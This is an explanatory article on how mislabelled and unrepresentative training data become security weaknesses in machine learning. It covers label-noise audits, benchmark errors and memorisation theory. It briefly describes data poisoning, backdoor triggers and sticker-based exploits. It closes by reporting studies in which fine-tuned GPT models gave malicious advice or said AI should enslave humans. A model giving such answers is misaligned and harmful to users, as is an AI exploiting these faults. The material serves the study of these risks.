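# Inaccurate, mislabelled and underrepresented data as a vulnerability in machine learning systems

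## What is a data fault, and when does it become a vulnerability?

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its makers collect records of some part of the world, train a model by adjusting its numbers until its outputs fit the records, and then use the model on new cases. Spam filters, speech recognition, chatbots and programs that read medical scans all work this way. Training relies only on these records, so an error or omission in them can cause the system to make errors.

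A data fault is anything a dataset gets wrong or leaves out about the part of the world it should describe. Most happen by accident, when people pick the wrong label, sensors fail, records go out of date, or nobody photographs rare cases. These faults make a system less accurate, and they are also a security problem because an attacker can exploit the resulting weaknesses without having caused them.

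### Examples, labels and the test set

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an instance with a label. In an example from *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), the instance is a picture of a cat or dog, and the label is the word "cat" or "dog". The task is called classification when the labels are categories and regression when they are numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature.

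In an invented example with round numbers, the makers of a road-sign recogniser for cars train it on 100,000 photographs, each with a label such as "speed limit 50" or "give way". Of these photographs, 1,000 have the wrong label and 20 show a sign under snow. The makers know neither figure. To measure how well the recogniser works, they keep back another 10,000 photographs from the same collection as a test set, which is not used in training. The recogniser's accuracy is the share of test photographs for which its answer matches the label.

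To apply that score to real roads, we must assume that the training photographs, the test photographs and the signs that cars will later pass all come from the same distribution, meaning the full range of cases and how often each one occurs. Diochnos describes this assumption as typical of the field and usually crucial to any rigorous guarantee. Write D for the distribution, c(x) for the correct label of a photograph x, and h(x) for the recogniser's answer. The recogniser's risk is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) when x is drawn at random from D. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but the error rate on a test set estimates it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that an estimate from k independent test examples differs from the risk by ξ or more is at most 2·exp(−2kξ²). For 10,000 photographs and a gap of two percentage points, this bound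 is about 0.0007, so a test set of that size is large enough to estimate the average error rate well.

This assurance is limited, though, because the test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels, so about 100 of them will be wrong too. A recogniser that read every sign correctly would score about 99% on this test, and one that had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes could score higher. Diochnos therefore uses a separate term, the disagreement rate, for error measured against labels of doubtful quality.

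Accuracy on snowy signs is even harder to estimate. Ten thousand test photographs contain two snowy signs on average, and there is about a one in seven chance that they contain none. With k = 2, Hoeffding's bound is 0.74 even for a gap of fifty percentage points, which is too high to be useful. A recogniser that misreads every snowy sign loses only roughly 0.02 percentage points of accuracy on the test, which nobody would notice. But when snow covers half the signs in a town, the same recogniser misreads that half. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

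A test set can fail in this way for years without anyone noticing. In *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data*, Müller (2022) examined ASVspoof 2019, a widely used collection of genuine and synthetic speech for training audio deepfake detectors. The length of the silence at the start of a recording strongly indicated whether the recording was genuine. A detector could score well using the silence alone, and Müller concludes that most related work from the preceding three years had considerably overestimated how well its detectors would perform on other data. The organisers of the ASVspoof challenge re-ran their official baselines with and without the silence and confirmed the result. Splitting the collection into training and test portions could not have exposed the problem, since both portions had it. In Müller's view, finding such a problem requires a person with a good idea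 of what the data should look like to compare the sample with that expectation.

### One photograph, from camera to model

Müller describes making a dataset as a sequence in which somebody samples the world, stores the result, has it labelled and trains a model on it. The data can go wrong at any of these stages.

Data can first go wrong at the camera. Low sun, a dirty lens or a failing sensor can produce a picture in which the 50 on the sign is illegible or looks like something else. The input is then wrong, since the label 50 matches the sign but not the picture. Data can also be corrupted in storage. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, describes a case at Facebook in which an intermittent fault returned a file size of zero for valid files. The decompression software failed on those files, and entries went missing from the output database. *Robust AI*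 classes this as silent data corruption because no error detection caught it.

A hired annotator, a worker on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or a partly automatic process then supplies the label. Müller observes that the work is monotonous, and the entry for 80 may be just below the entry for 50, so an annotator can easily select the wrong one. Diochnos lists ambiguous cases and faulty annotation software as further causes of wrong labels. Wrong labels that no one planted to cause harm, such as the 1,000 in the example, are called label noise.

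A record can also be correct when it is made and become outdated later. If the road authority introduces a new design for its speed-limit signs, older photographs are still labelled correctly, but they show signs that are no longer on the roads. Checking each photograph against its label will not reveal this problem. Outdated information can also produce wrong labels, for example if the team takes its labels from the authority's register of signs and the register is a year behind.

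A coverage gap is a kind of situation that occurs in use but is rare in or absent from the training data. The survey cars drove mainly between April and October, so only 20 pictures show snow, and they never passed a sign lit at night by the blue lamps of an ambulance. Coverage gaps are the hardest faults to find by inspecting the data, because there may be no record of the missing situation.

After training, the photograph remains only as small adjustments spread across the model's parameters. Ordinary software often crashes or shows an error message when it fails, but a machine learning system, as *Robust AI* puts it, "often fails silently". For example, the recogniser outputs 80 in the same form as it would have output 50.

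Müller pairs each kind of data mistake with an attack that enters at the same point. Sampling can go wrong by accident, when a survey misses the winter, or on purpose, when an outsider feeds prepared items into the collection. Labels can be wrong because an annotator was tired or because somebody altered them.

### Fault, vulnerability, threat and exploit

Reliability engineers and security engineers used to have separate vocabularies, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to join in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They wrote that reliability researchers had realised they were addressing only part of the problem by studying only faults without malice. In their scheme, a failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.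 A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. In the road-sign case, the failure is that the car reads a 50 sign as 80. The fault is whatever the bad labels left in the trained recogniser, and it can stay dormant for months until the car encounters a sign that triggers it.

Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as "an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system", which does not require an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the same view in much of its security glossary. The most relevant definition on its *vulnerability* page describes a weakness that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger", though some of the other definitions there mention only exploitation. The broader definition suits data better because the same weakness in a model can be exposed by the weather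 or by an attacker.

On that reading, a data fault becomes a vulnerability when it makes the trained system behave wrongly on some input it could receive from outside. Many faults don't. One mislabelled 50 sign among several thousand correct ones, for example, may not change the recogniser's answers. A fault can be a vulnerability even if it entered before anyone had written the final software. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, says vulnerabilities can originate at any point from the design phase to deployment, and data collection falls within that period.

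A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through the system. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* lists four types of threat source: hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment or software, and disasters or accidents beyond the organisation's control. In its example, a server could go offline because of an attacker, a malicious administrator, a careless administrator, a hardware fault or a power cut. To exploit a vulnerability is to use it, normally on purpose. Security engineers also commonly use "an exploit" to mean the particular input or piece of code that does this, which for the recogniser might be one altered sign.

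Three terms for attacks on machine learning come from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later NIST publication by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. Diochnos distinguishes it from noise because the poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt. A backdoor is a learned response to a particular trigger, such as a small square of white pixels. The trigger changes the model's output, but the model's behaviour otherwise looks normal. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly after training, without changing the training data, so that the model gets it wrong.

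Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws, such as plain inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary, because the research literature on attacks does not cover them. That boundary is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but it leaves open whether 20 snowy photographs are a security problem.

### The average and the attacker's choice

Suppose a data fault makes the recogniser misread one in every 1,000 signs that cars pass in ordinary traffic. A driver who passes 50 signs a day would encounter the fault about once every twenty days, and the makers could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy. But an attacker who knows which signs the recogniser misreads, and can put one up, could trigger the fault every time.

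Let E be the set of inputs on which the recogniser fails. Accidental failures happen at the rate at which D produces members of E, here 0.001, and a test set estimates this rate. The attacker does not draw from D, so the rate does not determine whether an attack is possible. Let A be the set of inputs that the attacker can produce. An attack is possible whenever A and E have a member in common, even if that member has never appeared in traffic.

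Two recognisers with the same score can therefore differ greatly in safety. For example, two might each misread one sign in 1,000, making both 99.9% accurate. The first fails when the car's own vibration blurs the picture in a way that no one can predict or repeat. The second reads those pictures correctly but fails on any sign with a certain sticker, which one sign in 1,000 happens to have. A vandal can make the second recogniser fail by putting that sticker on more signs, but can do little to exploit the blur. Average accuracy measures the accidental harm from either recogniser but shows almost nothing about the deliberate harm.

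Attackers who build backdoors want a fault that hardly affects average performance but that they can trigger on demand. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, because otherwise it would impair the system's normal performance and make users suspicious. A rare accidental fault may also hardly affect average performance, and anyone who learns how to reproduce it can trigger it on demand.

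The usual risk calculation needs care for the same reason. NIST treats risk as a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is. Past frequency is a fair guide to likelihood for hail or a worn-out sensor. For an adversary, likelihood depends on capability, intent and targeting. Adversaries also change their methods or targets when they notice a safeguard, which NIST calls threat shifting. Müller multiplies probability by damage for the threats in his thesis and finds the product roughly constant, with the rarer threats doing more harm. That is plausible as a rough overview of research topics, but it gives little help in rating a single known fault, whose probability can jump from 0.001 to nearly 1 once someone able and willing to exploit it learns of it.

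Not every data fault can be exploited. The engineering society IEEE points out in its account of the term that a vulnerability does no harm by itself, because someone must be capable of exploiting it and have a way to reach it. With a data fault, the attacker must be able to find the fault and produce an input that exploits it.

How hard it is to find a failure depends largely on how easily an attacker can test inputs. An attacker who owns a copy of the recogniser can feed it ordinary photographs and check the answers by eye. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, about 3,000 tries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the system locks the attacker out after ten tries, the chance is about 1%. Attackers can also do better than searching at random. Anybody can guess that a collection of road photographs includes too few with snow, and test snowy scenes first.

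An attacker must also produce the input that triggers the fault, and the difficulty depends on the fault. Someone standing at the roadside cannot trigger a failure that depends on a defect inside the car's own camera. They cannot make it snow either, though a patient attacker can wait for snow. Anyone can use a sticker, and where a system accepts uploaded files, the user controls the entire input. An attack that only sometimes works can still be worthwhile. Someone with a one in two chance of locating the fault and a one in five chance of reproducing it on the road succeeds one time in ten, which is a hundred times the rate at which ordinary traffic encounters it.

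## How many labels are wrong, and where do the errors come from?

In the road-sign example, 1% of the labels were wrong. Audits of real datasets have reported error rates from 0.15% to about 70%. Some of that spread comes from how people made the labels, and some from how the auditors chose which labels to check.

### How a label comes to be wrong

Annotators often work quickly, for little money, on material they know little about. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk three cents to label ten small images, with a large bonus for those who completed more batches than average. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recorded how long people took to check a photograph in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Crowd workers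 took 5 seconds on average, while experts, who looked up any category they did not know, took 67. Lack of knowledge also causes errors without time pressure. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) traces the wrong labels in a collection of scanned documents to non-specialists, who later added category tags to material indexed for litigation.

Some items have no single right label. An ImageNet photograph may show two of the 1,000 categories but carry only one label, and the category list uses the name "crane" for both the bird and the machine. Questions can also be unclear. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which adapts English tests of spoken question answering to Korean, reports wrong reference answers for 221 of 4,308 questions, or 5.1%. The rate was 13.4% in one component, Web Questions, mainly because the acceptable answers were underspecified or depended on the date, and 0.1%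 in a set of reasoning problems. Language models checked these corrections, so the figures are rougher than those from a human audit.

Sometimes a program supplies the label. In MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, GPT-4 extracted values from patients' records and a script computed the reference answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a case where GPT-4 apparently mistook haemoglobin for albumin, which gave a physiologically impossible value. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice. A bug like this repeats the same error for every patient it affects, whereas a tired annotator makes occasional mistakes.

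Dataset makers also record something easy to observe as a stand-in for what they want to know. For example, to train a program to find security flaws in source code, researchers often label code "vulnerable" if developers changed it in a security fix. Babar (2023), in *Data Quality for ML Based Software Security Solutions*, identifies two sources of error in this method. Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the vulnerable code keeps the label "safe". They also mix security fixes with unrelated changes, so harmless code gets the label "vulnerable".

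### Three patterns of label noise

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can differ greatly in where the errors fall. For a photograph x of a sign of kind i, let T_ij(x) be the probability that the annotator labels it j. Researchers sort label noise into three types by what T_ij depends on.

Noise is *completely at random* when every label has the same chance ε of being wrong and all the wrong labels are equally likely. With K kinds of sign, T_ij is then ε/(K−1) for each wrong label j. Suppose a software bug replaces 1% of the labels at random in a collection that has 41 kinds of sign and 5,000 photographs of a 50 sign. About 50 of those photographs get a wrong label, spread over 40 other signs, so only one or two are labelled 80.

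Noise is *class-dependent* when T depends on the true label but not on the picture. One example is the annotator accidentally choosing 80 instead of 50 from the menu. If this happens for 1% of the signs that show 50, there are again 50 wrong labels, but all of them are 80.

Noise is *instance-dependent* when T varies with the picture. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 photographs were taken facing a low sun, and annotators read half of those as 80. The total is still 50 wrong labels, all of them 80. An auditor who counted the errors, or tabulated which signs annotators confused, would get the same result as for the menu slip, even though the errors are now all in the low-sun photographs, where half the labels are wrong.

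Diochnos abbreviates the three types as NCAR (noisy completely at random), NAR (noisy at random) and NNAR (noisy not at random). The term "noisy at random" is easy to misread, since it includes noise that depends on the class.

Wei and colleagues studied which type of label error human annotators produce. They had workers relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour images with ten and a hundred categories, and treated the original labels as correct. Three workers labelled every CIFAR-10 image. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9.03%. At least one of the three was wrong on 40.21% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, this figure would have been about 44%, so the workers tended to make mistakes on the same images.

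Only one worker labelled each image in CIFAR-100, and 40.20% of the labels were wrong. Some of these images fit more than one category, so part of that figure is a matter of opinion. Having several workers vote on each label would not have fixed every error. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common answer was wrong, and asking more people would tend to confirm it.

Workers confused trucks with automobiles in roughly 25 to 30% of cases, far more often than other pairs, and mistook snakes and worms for each other in about 20% of those images. Wei and colleagues tested whether these errors depended only on the true class and concluded that they also depended on the individual image. Their percentages come from cheap relabelling, not from the CIFAR labels researchers normally use. In the original test sets, Northcutt and colleagues found that 0.54% of CIFAR-10 labels and 5.85% of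 CIFAR-100 labels were wrong.

### Ten test sets and the ranking of models

Northcutt and colleagues audited the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They first used confident learning, a method that flags suspicious labels using a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged label, or a sample of them in the two largest sets, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as wrong. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% in QuickDraw (quick sketches).

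These are lower bounds, because nobody had checked the labels that the method did not flag. The audit put ImageNet's error rate at about 6%. Experts then checked one unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 categories and rejected 16% of the labels, which puts the rate for the whole set nearer 20%. But more than half of the rejected photographs showed both the labelled category and another one, and only 3.2% of all those checked had a clearly better label. ImageNet's error rate therefore depends partly on whether an incomplete label counts as an error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* found a similar gap, though incomplete labels explain less of it. Reviewers judged 11.8% of test pages wrong or doubtful, whereas confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%.

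Correcting the ImageNet labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. The order reversed only on the photographs whose labels the workers had replaced, where NASNet-large fell from 1st to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at reproducing the annotators' systematic mistakes. They also discarded correctly labelled photographs to simulate a test set with more label errors. When the mislabelled share rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

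Part of the reversal may come from how the subset was chosen. A ResNet-50 was used to find photographs with suspected label errors, and a photograph entered the subset only if people preferred the label that the method proposed. Models similar to ResNet-50, whatever their size, would probably do well on such photographs.

### Labels for security tools

A network intrusion detector watches traffic and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. It learns from flows, which are summaries of individual connections. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) explains that dataset makers commonly label flows by the time of the attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim. This method labels innocent connections between the same machines during that time as malicious, and any attack traffic after the recorded end as harmless.

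CIC-IDS2017 is among the most used of these datasets. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports labelling errors, miscalculated features and wrong protocols from CICFlowMeter, the software that converted the dataset's raw traffic into flows. Other researchers have since released corrected versions. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites work by Lanvin and colleagues showing that the errors substantially change detectors' measured performance. The cleaned copy used in that paper has 1.4 million harmless flows but only 104 web attacks. Each test includes 32 of those attacks, so one wrong label among them changes the measured detection rate by about three percentage points.

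Labels are less accurate in datasets of vulnerable code. Babar reports that 80% of labels are accurate in Devign, 54% in Big-Vul and 29% in D2A. He also reports that inaccurate labels reduce the performance of vulnerability detectors by 30 to 80% on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a standard measure. The faults a detector misses stay in the software, where an attacker can look for them.

### Errors in tests of language models

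Developers compare language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with an answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) notes that the keys usually stay frozen after release, and that makers of later benchmarks copy them, errors included. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. Maintenance can leave many errors in place. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks. The BIRD team's November 2025 update left 47 of those 68 unchanged.

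Closer review can greatly increase the estimated error rate of a dataset, as it did for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) repeated an original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty. At the time, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the figure at 42%. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

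In coding benchmarks, the answer key is a set of software tests. SWE-bench Verified takes real bug reports from public projects and counts a model's fix as correct if it passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. These tests can reject a correct fix. In one task, the tests call a function by a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

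That percentage applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and nobody audited the other 362. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had failed. Because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong, tasks chosen this way are more likely to be flawed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds the same concentration of errors in image benchmarks built from pictures that models get wrong.

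OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Reviewers using AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. An independent auditor's forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives a lower estimate of 15 to 24% for the whole set. However, it counts only tasks that a model cannot reasonably solve, while OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too lenient.

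| Test set | Items checked | Wrong among those checked | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Northcutt and colleagues) | 5,440 flagged, of 50,000 | 54% | at least 6% |
| BIRD (*SALUS*) | 200 at random, of 1,534 | 34% | about 34% |
| FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | all 350 | 42% | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 138 that a model often failed, of 500 | 59% | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (OpenAI) | 286 flagged, of 731 | 70–87% | 27–34% |

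### Why a wrong test set hides failures

Errors in FrontierMath seem to have given models lower scores than they deserved, just as wrong test labels limited a perfect road-sign recogniser to about 99%. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's summary, Epoch AI found that scores rose across the board after the correction while the ranking stayed similar. Such errors matter for safety even though they make a system seem worse than it is, because they make its real failures harder to find. If the recogniser misreads 50 test photographs, the 100 or so wrong labels bring the list of apparent errors to about 150. Two in three are the annotators' mistakes, and an engineer who keeps finding bad labels has good reason to stop checking the list.

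A faulty answer key can also mark wrong answers as correct. Engineers reviewing SWE-bench Pro found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too lenient to catch an incomplete fix. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included details from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't clearly specify. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the material in training, in which case the score measured exposure to the benchmark instead of skill.

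The worst case for security is a model that makes the same mistakes as the test labels. If a test set labels an attack as harmless traffic, a detector that misses the attack is scored as correct, and one that catches it is scored as raising a false alarm. Similarly, suppose the test set has ten low-sun photographs of a 50 sign, and annotators have labelled five of them 80. A recogniser that reads all ten correctly scores five out of ten, and so does one that reads all ten as 80, even though the second would misread the sign on the road in low sun.

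## What does a model learn from wrong labels?

Whether a neural network repeats its annotators' mistakes depends mainly on how consistent the mistakes are and how long training lasts. Consistent errors affect what the network learns from the start, while scattered errors have little effect until it memorises them later in training.

### One wrong label during training

For each photograph, the recogniser outputs a probability for every kind of sign. The training program computes a loss from this output, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the recogniser gave the photograph's label. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. After each small batch of photographs, the program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Photographs with a low p affect this change more, because each photograph pushes its label's score up in proportion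 to 1 − p.

In the earlier example, the annotator mislabelled 50 of the 5,000 photographs of a 50 sign as 80 by a slip in the menu. Early in training, the network has learned only broad features, such as the shapes of the digits, and gives nearly the same output for all 5,000. The correct labels pull that output towards 50 and the wrong ones pull it towards 80. The pulls balance when the output is 99% for 50 and 1% for 80, because 4,950 photographs then pull with a strength of 0.01 each and 50 photographs with a strength of 0.99 each. At that point, a correctly labelled photograph has a loss of 0.01 and a mislabelled one has a loss of 4.6. The wrong labels have done almost no harm, because the recogniser still classifies every photograph as a 50 sign.

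But the loss can fall further. Every photograph has some detail that the others lack, such as a scratch on the post, and a large network has enough parameters to link that detail to the answer 80. If training continues, the network eventually outputs 80 for each of the 50 mislabelled photographs. This is memorisation, meaning that the network gives the label only because that example was in the training set. A model that fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels, is said to interpolate the data.

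The result is different for the 100 low-sun photographs of 50 signs, half of which annotators labelled 80. Low sun is a broad feature that a network can pick up early, and the recogniser learns to give 50 and 80 a probability of 50% each when it sees a 50 sign in low sun. The loss is then 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong, so it can't be used to pick out the wrong labels.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced some labels or images with random ones and found that the networks learned simple shared patterns first and memorised the noise afterwards. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that noisy examples push the parameters in inconsistent directions, which partly cancel, while examples that share a pattern push them the same way. This explanation applies to scattered errors, but the errors in low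 sun all push the parameters the same way, as a shared pattern does.

### Networks that fit random labels

A neural network can fit labels that have no relation to the data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, and a network with 1.65 million parameters still fitted all 50,000 labels. Its accuracy on the test set was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten categories. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted all of them, but scored about 86% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. These results count against researchers' earlier hope that networks do well on new data because training keeps them too simple to fit noise.

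In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly whatever the share of randomised labels, but test error rose steadily as that share grew. Whether the labels are right therefore cannot be judged from a perfect score on the training data.

The result was hard to reconcile with the theory of the time. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, gives the classical bound: the gap between a model's risk and its training error is at most about √(C/n), where n is the number of examples and C is the capacity of the model family, a measure of how varied a set of labels it can fit. If the family can fit any labels, C is at least comparable to n and the bound is useless. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the effective model class were simple, the training error on random labels would have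 been high, but it was not.

Networks don't necessarily learn real data by memorising each example. Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real data, it classified some images correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time, which suggests that it was using patterns that some images fit better than others. With random data, the differences between images were much smaller.

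### When fitting the noise does little harm

Some models fit noisy data exactly and still predict new cases almost as well as the best possible rule. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Statistics textbooks had warned that a model with zero training error would usually predict badly.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in a simple setting. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs and has more weights than there are training examples, so many choices of weights fit the data exactly. They studied the choice with the smallest total size. Up to constant factors, label noise with variance σ² then adds this much to the error on new data:

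σ² × (k/n + n/R)

Here k is the number of directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and R measures how many further directions they vary in only a little. With 10,000 examples, k = 100 and R = 1,000,000, the bracket is 0.02, so the model has fitted all the noise with little added error on new inputs. If R is 20,000 instead, the bracket is 0.51. The model can fit each example's noise using directions that hardly affect its predictions on new inputs, provided there are far more of these directions than examples. The theorem also requires the inputs' total variation to be small enough relative to n for the model to recover the true pattern.

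One of its assumptions is that the noise averages to zero for every input, and systematic errors break this. Suppose the recogniser outputs the speed limit as a number, and annotators enter 80 for half of the signs showing 50 in low sun. The average label for those pictures is 65, so a model that predicted the annotators' labels as well as possible would output 65. More photographs labelled by the same annotators would not change that output.

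Random noise can also do lasting harm to real networks. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained an image network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the labels at random. When the network fitted every label, its test error rose with the noise, and enlarging the training set did not remove the added error. They call this tempered overfitting, meaning that with unlimited data the error settles above the best possible value but below that of guessing. The same effect arises in a simple program that copies the label of the most similar training photograph. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, about 1% of its answers will be wrong, however many photographs it has.

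This result is compatible with the linear one because the two rest on different assumptions. Most proofs of benign overfitting assume that the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues kept the dimension fixed and let the number of examples grow. They also found that networks were benign if training stopped early. On handwritten digits, a network was benign after one pass through the data, but one of the same design was tempered when trained until it fitted every label. Belkin notes that stopping early is common in practice. Stopping early may also limit the vulnerability to adversarial examples that memorised errors create, a separate harm that average test error does not measure.

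### Why a model has to memorise rare examples

Stopping training early prevents a network from memorising rare correct examples as well as wrong labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model needs to memorise those rare examples when its data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together common.

He treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as 50 signs under snow. In a training set of n examples, a subpopulation with a frequency near 1/n will often appear exactly once. If that example's label can't be inferred from the rest of the data, the model must memorise it to do well on similar cases. Other single examples come from much rarer subpopulations that may never turn up again, so memorising them gains almost nothing. The two kinds can't be told apart from one example, so the best policy is to memorise them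 all.

In the simplest version of his model, where all labels are correct, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model fails to fit)

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. He works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. There, τ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. By his estimate, a model that does not fit them will have an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable. If some labels may be wrong, memorising still pays as long as the given label is the most likely one, though the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less certain.

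Suppose the road-sign collection contains a correctly labelled photograph of a snowy 50 sign and a photograph of a clear 50 sign mislabelled as 80. The snow hides part of the first digit, so partway through training the network classifies the snowy sign as 30 and gives the correct label, 50, a probability of only 1%. It also gives the clear sign's wrong label, 80, a probability of 1%. Both photographs therefore have a loss of 4.6.

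Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that the model outputs an example's label after training with that example, minus the same probability after training without it. If training runs until the network fits every example, this difference is close to 1 for both photographs. Neither the loss nor the memorisation score can distinguish the mislabelled photograph from the snowy 50 sign. A filter that discards every photograph with a loss above 4 removes the wrong label, but it also removes the only example of a snowy 50 sign.

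However, the dataset has thousands of similar pictures labelled 50 for the clear sign and none for the snowy one. Feldman says a model can infer the correct label from such pictures, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful. If the annotator had mislabelled the snowy sign instead, nothing else in the dataset would reveal the error. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, describes mislabelled samples as statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations. This is right for isolated examples but too strong for a wrong label among many correct ones.

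Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on image networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). The networks memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but also examples that significantly improved their accuracy on visually similar test images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports similar support from language processing, but also that memorisation may reduce accuracy when a large share of the labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

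### Language models fine-tuned on wrong answers

Developers adapt a trained language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of questions and answers, with the answers serving as labels. Wrong answers can change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, whereas mislabelled images of road signs mostly affect how a recogniser classifies signs.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers gave malicious advice, said AI should enslave humans, or were otherwise misaligned, meaning harmful in ways the model's makers did not intend. The original model gave no such answers to the same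 questions. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the answers matters more than the code itself.

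*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from wrong advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o included robbing a bank among its suggestions when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

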